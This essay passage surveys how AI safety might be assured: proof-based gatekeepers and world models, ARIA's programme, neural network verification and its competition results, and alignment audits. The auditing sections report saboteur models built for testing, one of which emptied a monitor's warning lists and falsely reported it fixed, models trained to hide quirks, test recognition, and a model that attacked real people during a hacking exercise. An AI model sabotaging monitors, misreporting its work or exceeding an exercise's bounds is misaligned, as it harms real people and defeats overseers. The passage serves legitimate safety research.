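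Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a way to quantify such doubts. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system with a proof should stay safe for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. The tank takes 8,640 steps a day. With ε at one in a million, the guaranteed probability of staying safe is about 99% for a day but only 4% for a year. The tank might well do better, since not every error in the model causes a flood, but the proof no longer guarantees it. To guarantee 99% for a year, ε would have to be about three in a billion. Letting the approval expire each day helps only if somebody then tests the sensor and the valve.

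The specification also doesn't require the controller to perform well. If every action the network proposes fails the check, the fallback controls the tank, which stays safe but gains nothing from the network. Contaminated water doesn't violate the specification either. On the scales above, the proof is of the highest grade, and the specification is at level 3 of 7.

### How much of the world a model can cover

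Critics of guaranteed safety argue that the dangers people most want to exclude are nothing like the tank, whose physics fits on one line. Proofs apply to systems of symbols, and no complete set of symbolic rules exists for biology, chemistry or human behaviour. Even with complete rules, a prover would need to know the starting state, and nobody has that data for a human body or a busy street. Engineers who use formal methods on physical machines have so far claimed much less. For the landing of the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, they checked the design of an onboard computer against every legal input but proved nothing about whether the craft would land safely.

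One of the framework's own examples, given by Dalrymple and colleagues, is a system that would verify, for any DNA sequence a customer orders, that the risk of harmful use is below a set limit. This would be difficult for a new virus, because the system would have to predict the virus's effect on people. In 2022, simulating 20 minutes in the life of one exceptionally simple cell was close to the limit of what researchers could do, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. Better computers and better AI since then are very unlikely to have closed that gap.

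Omohundro and his co-authors on the framework anticipate much of this. They respond to the point about missing rules by noting that physicists' best theories are extremely accurate in the conditions that matter, so a model could in principle be a proved simplification of those theories. They concede the point about starting conditions, because whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that don't follow from physics. People would have to infer those facts from data and allow generously for what they don't know.

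The tank proof includes such an allowance. It covers every pattern of demand up to 5 cm per step, without modelling the people who draw the water. Dalrymple and colleagues propose treating human behaviour in the same way, by proving safety for a whole set of possible behaviours. This works well when even the worst behaviour in the set is tolerable. It works much less well for a chatbot, because readers could do something harmful with almost any useful answer, and a gatekeeper that allowed for every possible use would block nearly everything.

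Proponents also argue that an AI system dangerous enough to threaten humanity would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if it can predict the world that well, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument seems weak because an attacker needs only one plan that works and can try several, whereas a gatekeeper has to be right about every action it lets through. The system's predictions might also be encoded in its weights in a form that no one can audit.

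Their most general reply is that every approach to safety rests on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and a world model at least makes them explicit. They are right, and this is an advantage over tests, whose assumptions often go unstated. But their approach also adds a model of the outside world to the trusted base, and most of the remaining risk would be in that model.

A more practical answer is Tegmark and Omohundro's advice to start with properties that are easy to state. If the specification for their DNA synthesis machine is a list of forbidden sequences, the gatekeeper only has to compare strings and needs no model of the human body. That could stop someone from ordering smallpox, but not a new virus that isn't on the list. A capable AI system might be especially good at designing such a virus.

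### ARIA's programme and its change of direction

Dalrymple took the proposal to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, where he directed a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that frontier AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind gatekeepers.

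In November 2025 the agency cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI systems to write the models and proofs. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. He would probably have rejected every team that applied. The £18 million went instead to tools that general-purpose models would use to write and check proofs.

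ARIA later also dropped a planned call for projects on physical systems, although existing projects continue. One of them models pharmaceutical supply chains, after interviews with more than 80 people who work in them. On its *Safeguarded AI* programme page, the agency says rapid progress had falsified the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Anyone who can download such a model can run it without a gatekeeper.

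Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, writes in her revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme therefore now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. She cites HACMS as evidence that verified components can survive sustained attack. Kathleen Fisher, who started HACMS, now runs ARIA.

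None of this shows that gatekeepers would fail. ARIA ended the machine-learning work because general models were getting better at the job, which, if anything, makes the verifier easier to build. The doubt about consensus is about whether governments and companies will adopt gatekeepers, and doesn't affect whether a proof would hold if they did. Ammann also keeps the original design within the programme's scope, as a main controller with a monitor and a backup, and a certificate for their combined behaviour.

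The move to cybersecurity is harder to interpret. ARIA says it is urgent because AI makes attackers more capable, and that software offers faster feedback. But a world model is also easiest to write for software, because people designed the machine it describes. Dalrymple proposed a verified firewall as the next demonstration, and verifying one requires no theory of human cells. If it succeeds, it will extend what HACMS established about isolating and protecting software, but it will provide little evidence about whether a gatekeeper can supervise a network that balances a power grid or designs a clinical trial. The call that ARIA dropped was meant to test such uses.

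## The case for proving properties of the trained network itself

The proofs about the helicopter and the tank hold no matter what the untrusted component does. Other researchers try to prove properties of the network's own behaviour, which is in several ways easier than verifying old C code.

A network has no pointers, and none of the shared data or interfering threads that made PikeOS hard to verify. Each layer computes its outputs from those of earlier layers, and nothing else can change the result. A single pass also has no loop that needs an invariant.

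A verifier can also run the network any number of times, because running it is only arithmetic. It can search for failures by adapting the calculation used in training to work out how the output would change if each input, instead of each weight, changed slightly. If it finds a failure, the developers can train the network further, whereas in a C kernel a person or an AI agent has to find the faulty line.

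A network made of the simple layers described earlier also has finitely many cases to check, so in theory a thorough verifier will eventually prove a property or find an input that violates it. No algorithm can do this for all ordinary programs.

However, these advantages apply to the network as a mathematical object, and the software around it is less precisely defined. Most verifiers read networks in a file format called ONNX. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the format has no formal semantics. Its documentation defined convolution, the main operation in many image classifiers, in one sentence.

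### Bounds and cases

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and two hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ − h₂

Researchers call the function max(0, z) a ReLU, short for rectified linear unit. Suppose the specification requires that the output y is never negative.

The method that needs the least computation is interval bound propagation, which passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, so h₁ does too. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, and since the ReLU turns negative values into zero, h₂ lies between 0 and 1. So y is at least 0 − 1 = −1. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because it combines the smallest h₁, which requires both inputs to be 0, with the largest h₂, which requires x₁ to be 1.

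Linear bound propagation does better by keeping track of how each unit depends on the inputs. Since x₁ + x₂ is never negative, h₁ always equals x₁ + x₂. The graph of h₂ bends at zero, so the verifier draws a straight line above it, which gives h₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. Subtracting this from h₁ gives

y ≥ x₁/2 + 3x₂/2 − 1/2

and the right-hand side is never below −1/2. That is closer, but still not enough.

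To finish the proof, the verifier splits the problem at the point where h₂ bends:

- If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₂ = x₁ − x₂, so y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which is at least 0.
- If x₁ < x₂, then h₂ = 0, so y = x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.

These cases cover every input, so y is never negative.

Only h₂ needed a split, because the verifier could not determine in advance whether its ReLU would pass the value through or output zero. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) explains that each split creates two problems, one for each state of the unit. With k undecided units there can be 2^k cases, which is 1,024 for ten units and over a million for twenty. Modern tools avoid many of these cases by computing bounds after each split. If the bounds prove the property in one case, the tool drops that case and splits only the others.

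No method is likely to avoid the explosion every time. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A suspected counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but no known algorithm can always find one, or rule one out, in a reasonable time as networks grow. The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Each input stands for a true-or-false variable, and small groups of ReLUs compute "and", "or" and "not", so the output reaches a certain value only if the inputs solve the puzzle. A fast method for verifying every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which computer scientists generally believe is impossible.

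This result concerns the worst case, and real networks are often easier to verify. Katz and colleagues tested their tool on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network has 300 ReLUs, each either active or inactive, so checking every combination would mean about 10^90 cases. Their tool split a ReLU into its two cases only when it had to, and it could ignore many of the units altogether. It proved, for example, that one network always reports no conflict when the other aircraft is far enough away, within stated ranges of angle and speed.

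### What verifiers could settle in 2026

Researchers have compared their tools every year since 2020 in a competition called VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) ranked seven tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reported on thirteen tools from eleven teams.

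Each question in the competition consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150. The main track had 24 sets of questions, and the organisers scaled the points on each set so that the best tool got 100.

α,β-CROWN won in both years. It combines linear bounds with splitting and runs on graphics processors. In 2026 it scored 2,344 out of a possible 2,400 and settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that uses similar bounds but never splits, produced 544 proofs. Splitting probably accounts for much of the difference, although α,β-CROWN also has other refinements.

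The figure of 94% is flattering, because almost a third of the questions were about sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters (weights and constants), and the winner settled all of those. Its results on some of the other sets were as follows:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that each question covers | Settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for simple controllers | 1,000–4,000 | Every state within fixed limits | 12 of 12 |
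| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Ranges of five measurements, some very wide | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | One small image, with every value changed by up to 1/255 of the full range | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | One small image with slight changes | 160 of 200 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | One photograph, with changes to anything from one pixel to the whole image | 18 of 18 |

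The questions about images concern local robustness, meaning that a network's answer stays the same when a given input changes within a stated small range.

The number of undecided units affects the difficulty of a proof more than the size of the network does. VGG16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the transformers, yet the winner proved every property of VGG16 and only about 60% of those of the transformers. The number of undecided units depends on how much the input can vary. If a photograph changes very little, most of the ReLUs in VGG16 may stay in the same state throughout. One set of questions came from ReluSplitter, a program that rewrites a network so that it computes the same function with more undecided units, and this alone makes the property harder to prove.

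Transformers are also harder to bound than plain ReLU networks, because they multiply together quantities that both depend on the input. The questions in this set were hard too, because the α,β-CROWN team, who proposed them, left out any that an older method could easily prove. But the team also made the networks easier to verify by giving them two or three layers each and a simpler kind of normalisation.

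The tools have improved a great deal on networks of the same size. Individual ACAS Xu questions originally took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026 three tools settled all 186, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. One of these questions covers every distance up to 60,760 feet, every angle, and speeds of up to 1,200 feet per second. So verifiers can handle a large part of the input space for a very small network, or small changes to a single input for a much larger one, but they cannot yet handle a large part of the input space for the larger network.

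### Trusting the verifier

A tool called ACT, which came tenth overall in the competition, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, 77 more than the winner. This may be a real advance or a bug. The organisers check each counterexample by running the network, but they have no such check for proofs, so a tool loses points for a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. The team behind the transformer questions had removed those with easily found counterexamples, and warned that the set might therefore fail to reveal unsound tools. ACT also received ten penalties on other sets for wrong answers or missing counterexamples.

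Even the winner received one such penalty, on a set of questions with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Users of this kind of verifier have to trust all of a large program, whereas users of a proof assistant only have to trust a small checker. Ladner and colleagues say a longer-term goal is to make the tools produce proofs. A simpler program could then check those proofs, as in proof-carrying code.

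Rounding errors are another difficulty. In earlier years the organisers allowed for them by accepting counterexamples that broke the rules by a tiny amount, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. The 2026 rules are stricter, but the verdict on an input very close to the limit can still depend on which version of the software runs the network, so the organisers specified a single version.

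Vibecheck came second, with 2,279 points. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and it beat several tools that research groups had been developing for years. So AI agents can now do much of the work of writing a verifier. But Vibecheck mostly combines known methods, and it had much the same limits as the winner, settling 111 of the 200 transformer questions.

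The proof assistants used for xv6 and lean-zip don't get round these limits. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2025) reports that the largest network anyone had verified entirely in a proof assistant had a few hundred units, while specialised verifiers could handle up to millions of units. Proof assistants work best when a proof divides into modules, and networks don't divide in any obvious way.

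### The distance to a language model

VGG16 is small by current standards. GPT-OSS 120B, one of the models that *ConVer* (2026) used to write contracts for ordinary programs, is a publicly downloadable language model. As its name suggests, it has roughly 120 billion parameters, almost 900 times as many as VGG16 and more than 1.5 million times as many as the transformers in the competition. Some downloadable language models are much larger.

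Work on language models has so far concentrated on small ones. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. A language model represents each word, or part of a word, as a list of numbers, and components called attention heads determine how much weight the model gives each earlier word. Zhang and colleagues tried to prove properties of these heads, for example that a head keeps giving the most weight to the same word when the numbers change slightly.

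They estimate that changes of the size they used are only 3 to 7% of the distance to the nearest other word, so the region around a sentence contains no other sentence that a user could type. For results beyond the first layer, they estimated one source of error from samples, with an added safety margin, so these results are weaker than a strict proof. With a version of GPT-2 almost three times as large, the method succeeded in 41% of cases, although attacks had found no failure in 91%. Each example took about 45 minutes.

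In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) say that verifiers do not yet scale to a full language model, so they examine GPT-2 and four other small models one layer at a time. To allow for real changes of wording, they take all the synonyms of a word and draw a region around the numbers that represent them. But they build a new region from examples at each layer instead of following the first one through the whole network, so the separate proofs don't combine into a proof about the model.

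Text also has an enormous number of possible inputs. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10^94 sequences of 20 words. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that treats the model as a black box would, in the worst case, have to try them all. A proof may still be possible, because a verifier can examine the weights. The proof of binary search covered a comparable number of arrays because it relied only on their order. But a proof about a language model would need a similar regularity, and it is unclear whether trained networks contain one that is simple enough.

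Sometimes the network doesn't have the property to be proved. Ladner and Althoff found that replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's prediction of the next word in 21% of cases. Some of these changes may be reasonable, because a different word can call for a different continuation, so it isn't clear that a good language model's prediction should always stay the same.

### Training a network so that it can be verified

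Legacy code usually does roughly what it should by the time anyone tries to verify it, but Daggitt and colleagues note that a network often fails to learn the required property from data alone. The competition included three road-sign classifiers that had apparently received no special training for robustness. The winner found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 questions about them, and no tool proved any of the properties.

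Developers can deal with this by adding the verifier's bound to the training loss:

total loss = (1 − κ) · L + κ · L_bound

Here L is the usual error on a training example, L_bound is the largest error that the interval bounds allow when the example changes within the stated range, and κ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two. Since the bounds depend on the weights through simple arithmetic, the training program can calculate how each weight affects L_bound and adjust the weights as usual.

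The small network above shows why this can reduce accuracy. Suppose its output is y = h₁ − a·h₂, where a is a weight that starts at 1. Interval bounds give y ≥ −a, and training can improve the bound by shrinking a. Once a reaches 0, interval bounds prove that y is never negative, without any splitting. But the network now computes x₁ + x₂ for every input, so when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, it outputs 1 instead of the original 0. The original network's output was never negative either, so training changed the network's answers only because interval bounds couldn't prove this without splitting.

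In practice, training settles on a compromise. Ladner and colleagues give figures for six image classifiers trained in this way with a recent method. These are four of them, with each network tested on 10,000 images:

| Images and permitted change to each value | Correct | Correct and proved robust | Verifier ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, up to 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, up to 2/255, wider network | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
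| CIFAR-10, up to 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, up to 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small pictures in ten categories, such as cats and lorries. A network trained on it in the ordinary way would have almost no proved robustness, because an attacker can nearly always find a tiny change to a picture that alters the network's answer. If the training loss includes the bound, a network can have a proof of robustness for two-thirds of the pictures, provided the changes are under 1% of the full range of pixel values.

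Training this way considerably reduces accuracy. Ordinary classifiers have long exceeded 95% on CIFAR-10, although they are usually larger, so not all of the gap is due to the training method. The two networks of the same design in the table allow a cleaner comparison. Allowing changes four times as large reduced accuracy from 83.5% to 57.2%, and even the larger change, 8/255, is only about 3% of the full range.

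The wider network got more pictures right, but its share of proofs was about 6 percentage points lower. The share of pictures on which the verifier ran out of time, after 1,000 seconds each, was almost 8 points higher, so the wider network could be just as robust as the narrower one without the verifier being able to prove it. Even networks trained for verification can therefore become harder to verify as they grow.

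Proving a property can be much less demanding when a network has only a few inputs and the property is close to what the network already learns from the data. Wei, Jia and colleagues, in *Building Verified Neural Networks for Computer Systems with Ouroboros* (2023), trained networks for five tasks inside databases and other computer systems. One network predicts where a key is stored in a sorted table, so the database only has to search nearby. The specification requires every prediction to be within a set distance of the right place, even for keys that aren't in the table.

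Wei and colleagues trained the network without a bound in the loss, ran a verifier, added any counterexamples to the training data with the right answers, and repeated the loop. This produced verified networks for all five tasks, with accuracy comparable to that of ordinary networks. For a table of 145,000 keys, the loop took four hours, whereas training with the verifier's bound in the loss had not succeeded after 24. The loop works well here because the networks have fewer than a dozen inputs, which makes a thorough search for counterexamples feasible. A network that processes images has thousands of inputs, so removing a few counterexamples would probably leave many others.

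### Whether this is still retrofitting

Proving a property of a trained network without changing its weights is retrofitting, just as verifying PikeOS was. But if developers include the bound in training from the start, they build the network and its proof together, as Tegmark and Omohundro recommend for ordinary programs. Taking this approach means admitting that existing networks are poor candidates for proof.

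Fine-tuning an existing network is an option in between. Ladner and Althoff tried this on a replacement network, which is a second network that imitates part of a model in a form people can interpret more easily. They took a published replacement network for GPT-2 and trained it further with the verifier's bounds. This reduced the proved limit on how far it could differ from GPT-2, for inputs near a given sentence, by about 90%. A kind of fine-tuning that restricts how the weights can change, and needs less computation, also helped. So it may be possible to make an existing network easier to verify without retraining it from scratch, although they fine-tuned only the replacement, not GPT-2 itself.

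Engineers also change ordinary software when they retrofit it, but on the helicopter they could rewrite only the critical parts. Changes to a network are harder to confine, because adjusting the weights to satisfy one property can alter the network's answers to unrelated inputs. The developers would have to repeat their tests, and the network would lose some of the trust that Beckert and colleagues give as a reason for keeping old code.

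Retraining a network is still far easier than rewriting a large program by hand, and for a small controller, a proof may be worth the loss of trust. The tradeoff looks much worse for a large language model. There seems to be no evidence yet that fine-tuning could make such a model verifiable, and the results on CIFAR-10 suggest that it could make the model much less capable.

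## The case for auditing deployed models instead of proving them safe

People most want assurance about large language models, which are also the systems furthest from being proven safe. Advocates of auditing would therefore settle for evidence short of proof.

In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds criticizes the reliance on proof. He maintains Hypothesis, a tool that generates inputs for Python programs and checks that a stated property holds for each, and he estimates that about a million developers use it. He likes formal verification and wants it to be one of several methods, but he thinks many papers claim too much for it. A proof closes the gap between the specification and the implementation, but leaves gaps between the properties people care about and the specification, and between the implementation and reality.

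He considers a model's weights intractable because even a small language model has a few billion, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. The 2026 competition results support this. He also says a proof's conclusions are irrelevant if it treats floating-point numbers as real numbers. That goes too far, because a bound with a comfortable margin can still hold despite rounding errors.

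The guaranteed-safety framework avoids having to analyse the weights by adding a world model, but Hatfield-Dodds objects that somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather they spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't. He says that proving synthetic DNA is safe for humans would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". This objection doesn't apply to the simpler task of checking DNA against a list of forbidden sequences.

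He favours using AI to write verified software, but doubts that explicit programs will outperform machine learning at what it does best. People will keep using networks for those tasks, so someone has to deal with the risk. He also doubts that people could stay safe by building only tools that answer questions. A user can turn such a tool into an agent with a simple loop that asks it which action would be best, sends the answer to a robot and repeats.

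Another argument for auditing is that developers must decide now whether to use a model, with whatever evidence they have. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues explain in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026) that Anthropic already uses its Claude models to write research code, generate training data and assess new models, so a flawed model could damage its successors.

### How old software earned its trust

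Most legacy code has never had a proof either. In 1996 the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who had devised a standard method of proving programs correct, asked in a paper how software had become so reliable without proof. He answered that programmers, much like other engineers, review designs, test products in many ways, remove errors that turn up in use, and add checks in case another part fails. *Software quality* (2018), a blog post about Hoare's paper, adds an economic argument. One bug can destroy a spacecraft, as happened with the Mars Climate Orbiter, but most bugs do little harm, and spending vastly more on verification is probably not a realistic alternative.

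The bug that Bloch found in Java's binary search, for example, presumably survived so long because hardly anyone searched an array large enough to trigger it.

Some of these practices carry over to networks. Developers can test a model, monitor it in use and retrain it when users report problems. Design review is harder because nobody can read a table of weights the way they would read C code, and the tools for interpreting weights are not yet reliable.

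A track record is also harder to build, because AI companies now replace their models within months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) counts experience with earlier models as evidence that new ones are unlikely to be severely misaligned. (A misaligned model is one that does not reliably act as its developers intend.) This is reasonable, because a company's successive models have a lot in common, but it is weaker evidence than years of experience with the same program.

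### What an audit involves

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an alignment audit as a systematic investigation of a model's tendencies, such as flattering users or pursuing hidden goals. Treutlein and colleagues ran a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic performs before it releases a model. The steps were roughly these:

1. The auditors decide what kinds of misconduct they are looking for, and write short descriptions of situations in which it might appear. Anthropic used about 700.
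2. An auditing agent called Petri, itself a language model, turns each description into a conversation with the model under test. It plays the user and makes up the files and error messages that the model sees. This produced about 2,100 transcripts.
3. A language model summarises each transcript and scores it for various kinds of bad behaviour, such as unprompted sabotage. Software then averages the scores and compiles an overall report.
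4. A person reads the transcripts with the worst scores and looks for further evidence of anything suspicious.
5. The auditor estimates how likely it is that the model is dangerous, and recommends whether to release it.

In an audit, a language model has to judge whether another model behaved acceptably, whereas a program can check a test of binary search against a right answer. On Dalrymple and colleagues' scale, the audit's standard for acceptable behavior is a level 2 specification, which means ordinary language interpreted by a black-box system.

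### Planting a flaw to test the auditors

If an audit finds nothing, the model may be sound or the auditors may have missed something. Researchers can find out how much auditors miss by planting a flaw in a model without telling the auditors what the flaw is or which model has it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an early exercise of this kind, which Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. Three of four teams found the model's hidden aim, which was to exploit the system that scored its answers.

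Treutlein and colleagues made three saboteurs from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They instructed the model to sabotage Anthropic's work and recorded what it did. Then they deleted the instructions and the model's private reasoning, and trained the model on what remained, so that it learned to commit sabotage without instructions. One saboteur learned from examples of blatant damage and two from examples meant to be subtle. One of those two also trained on invented documents about Claude turning against Anthropic after seeing severe safety violations. The set also included two harmless models.

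In one transcript, a program that checks other models' output for signs of danger kept running out of memory, and a saboteur had to repair it. The saboteur emptied the program's lists of warning signs, so that it could no longer detect deception, and reported the problem fixed.

Sam Bowman, a co-author who does a similar job in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to classify the five models blind, and he got all five right. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for the sabotaging models and below 50% for the harmless ones.

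The automated auditor would have done much worse by itself, because its overall report and average scores exposed only the blatant saboteur. It nearly always flagged individual acts of sabotage correctly, but all five models misbehaved erratically more often than Anthropic's released models do, so averaging hid the evidence against the two subtle saboteurs.

In other respects the exercise was easier than a real audit. Bowman knew he was looking for sabotage. The saboteurs had no training in hiding it, and they also damaged some code unrelated to Anthropic. The exercise might have missed a model that behaved well whenever it suspected an audit.

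Sheshadri and colleagues made the flaws harder to find. They trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 odd behaviours, and then trained them not to confess. Some versions, for example, gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. An AI agent working alone as the auditor could make ten guesses about each model, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right.

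The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation and 58.0% using the best tool. With that tool, a second model writes many varied text fragments, and the suspect model continues them outside the usual chat format, where it may reveal things it has learned not to say in conversation. Some of the suspect models had learned their behaviour from sample conversations and were then penalised for admitting to it. For these models, the success rate averaged only 22.2% across all the tools, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points.

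The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so a current one would probably do better. But the flawed models it audited may have been easier to catch than real ones, because training a model in one narrow behaviour tends to leave traces that a flaw with a more diffuse origin might not. Even better auditors will not catch everything, since Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that some deliberately planted flaws cannot be found by any feasible amount of testing.

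### What clean tests prove

Suppose a model passes every test. If it fails with probability p each time and the n tests are independent, the chance that it passes them all is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%.

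After 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03%, which would still allow 300,000 failures over a billion uses. The true number may be far smaller, or even zero, but 10,000 tests are too few to establish that. To lower the bound to one failure in a billion uses, testers would need three billion tests without a failure. A bound of 0.03% might be fine for a chatbot that gives recipes, but it is too high for a system where a single failure would be a catastrophe.

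The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent random samples of the inputs the model will receive in use. Treutlein and colleagues' audit was not designed to meet this condition. Its 2,100 conversations were based on about 700 descriptions, so they were not independent, and the descriptions were deliberately adversarial. Adversarial tests are good for finding failures, but they don't give a failure rate for normal use, and Treutlein and colleagues say that their scores are meaningful only for comparing models.

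The inputs can also change over time. Years of successful searches on small arrays gave Java's programmers no evidence about arrays of a billion elements.

The assumption fails against an adversary. If one phrasing in a million makes a model give dangerous help, 10,000 randomly chosen tests have a 99% chance of missing it. An attacker who finds the phrasing can use it repeatedly and publish it for others. A proof avoids this weakness because it covers every input, including those an attacker would choose.

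Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, avoid the question of what users will type by fixing a single prompt. There is still something to measure, because a language model normally picks each word at random according to a list of probabilities. The same prompt can therefore produce a thousand harmless answers and then a harmful one. They get an upper bound on the probability of a harmful answer by sampling, as above. (Theirs is about 3.7/n for a clean result, because they split the 5% between an upper and a lower limit.)

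They add a lower bound that is certain, rather than one with a 5% chance of error. The possible answers form a tree in which each branch is a possible next word with a known probability. A program explores the tree, starting with the branches that look most likely to turn harmful. When it reaches a harmful passage, it multiplies the probabilities along the path and adds the result to a running total. The model could produce every passage found this way, so the true probability of a harmful passage can't be lower than the total, even if the program searched the wrong branches.

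In one experiment, a small Llama model was asked for the ingredients of an explosive. Sampling found no harmful answers and gave an upper bound of about 5% on the probability of one. With the same amount of computation, a tree search proved that this probability was at least four in ten million. The true value could be anywhere between these bounds, which differ by a factor of more than 100,000.

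The method can therefore prove that a model is not perfectly safe on a given prompt, and it produces harmful answers that developers can use in retraining. But to show that a model is safe enough, developers need a low upper bound, and the tree search doesn't lower it. The specification was also crude, since an answer counted as harmful if it contained any of three chemical names.

### Models that recognise a test

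Testers of ordinary software usually assume that a program behaves the same way in a test as in use. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had broken this assumption by selling diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and cleaned up the exhaust only during them. Engineers wrote that code on purpose, but a language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was far better at this than earlier models, which made it hard to tell whether the model was really aligned or only acting that way.

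The 3/n bound is too low if the model behaves better when it recognises a test. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and that it recognises nine tests out of ten. Then only 1,000 of 10,000 clean tests are evidence about real use, and the bound on the failure rate there rises from 0.03% to 0.3%. In practice, nobody can correct the bound this way because nobody knows how many tests the model recognised.

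A model can also mistake reality for a test. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. AISI (2026) says that in the worst case the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code, but that this caused no real-world harm.

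Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the scenario in a simulation. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were part of the exercise. It also attacked in many situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. An auditor should therefore be slow to excuse bad behaviour in a test on the grounds that the model thought nothing was real, since it may also think so when the people are real.

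Good behaviour is just as hard to interpret. Newer Claude models attacked less when AISI tested them in the replayed scenario, but they also said more often that they were in a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

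One remedy is to make the tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a test setup whose transcripts no tested model could reliably distinguish from records of real use. But even realistic tests cover only some kinds of misconduct. In another set of AISI's tests, Claude Mythos Preview continued sabotage already under way in 7% of cases, and Claude Opus 4.7 never did. AISI advises caution about these results because the tests have limited coverage and because models are getting better at recognising tests.

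Developers can also monitor a model in real use, where there is no test for it to recognise. But monitoring detects misconduct only after it has started, so it works best for harm that people can stop or undo.

### An outside review of the evidence

Since no single kind of evidence is enough, Anthropic combines several in its *Risk Report*. The company argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that it is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour, and that its safeguards would probably limit the damage from many other kinds of misalignment. To rule out hidden misalignment, it relies on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a study of how it trained the current models, and an alignment assessment. It acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. The company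 raised its rating of the risk from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, reviewed this argument in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing, and METR kept all its conclusions.

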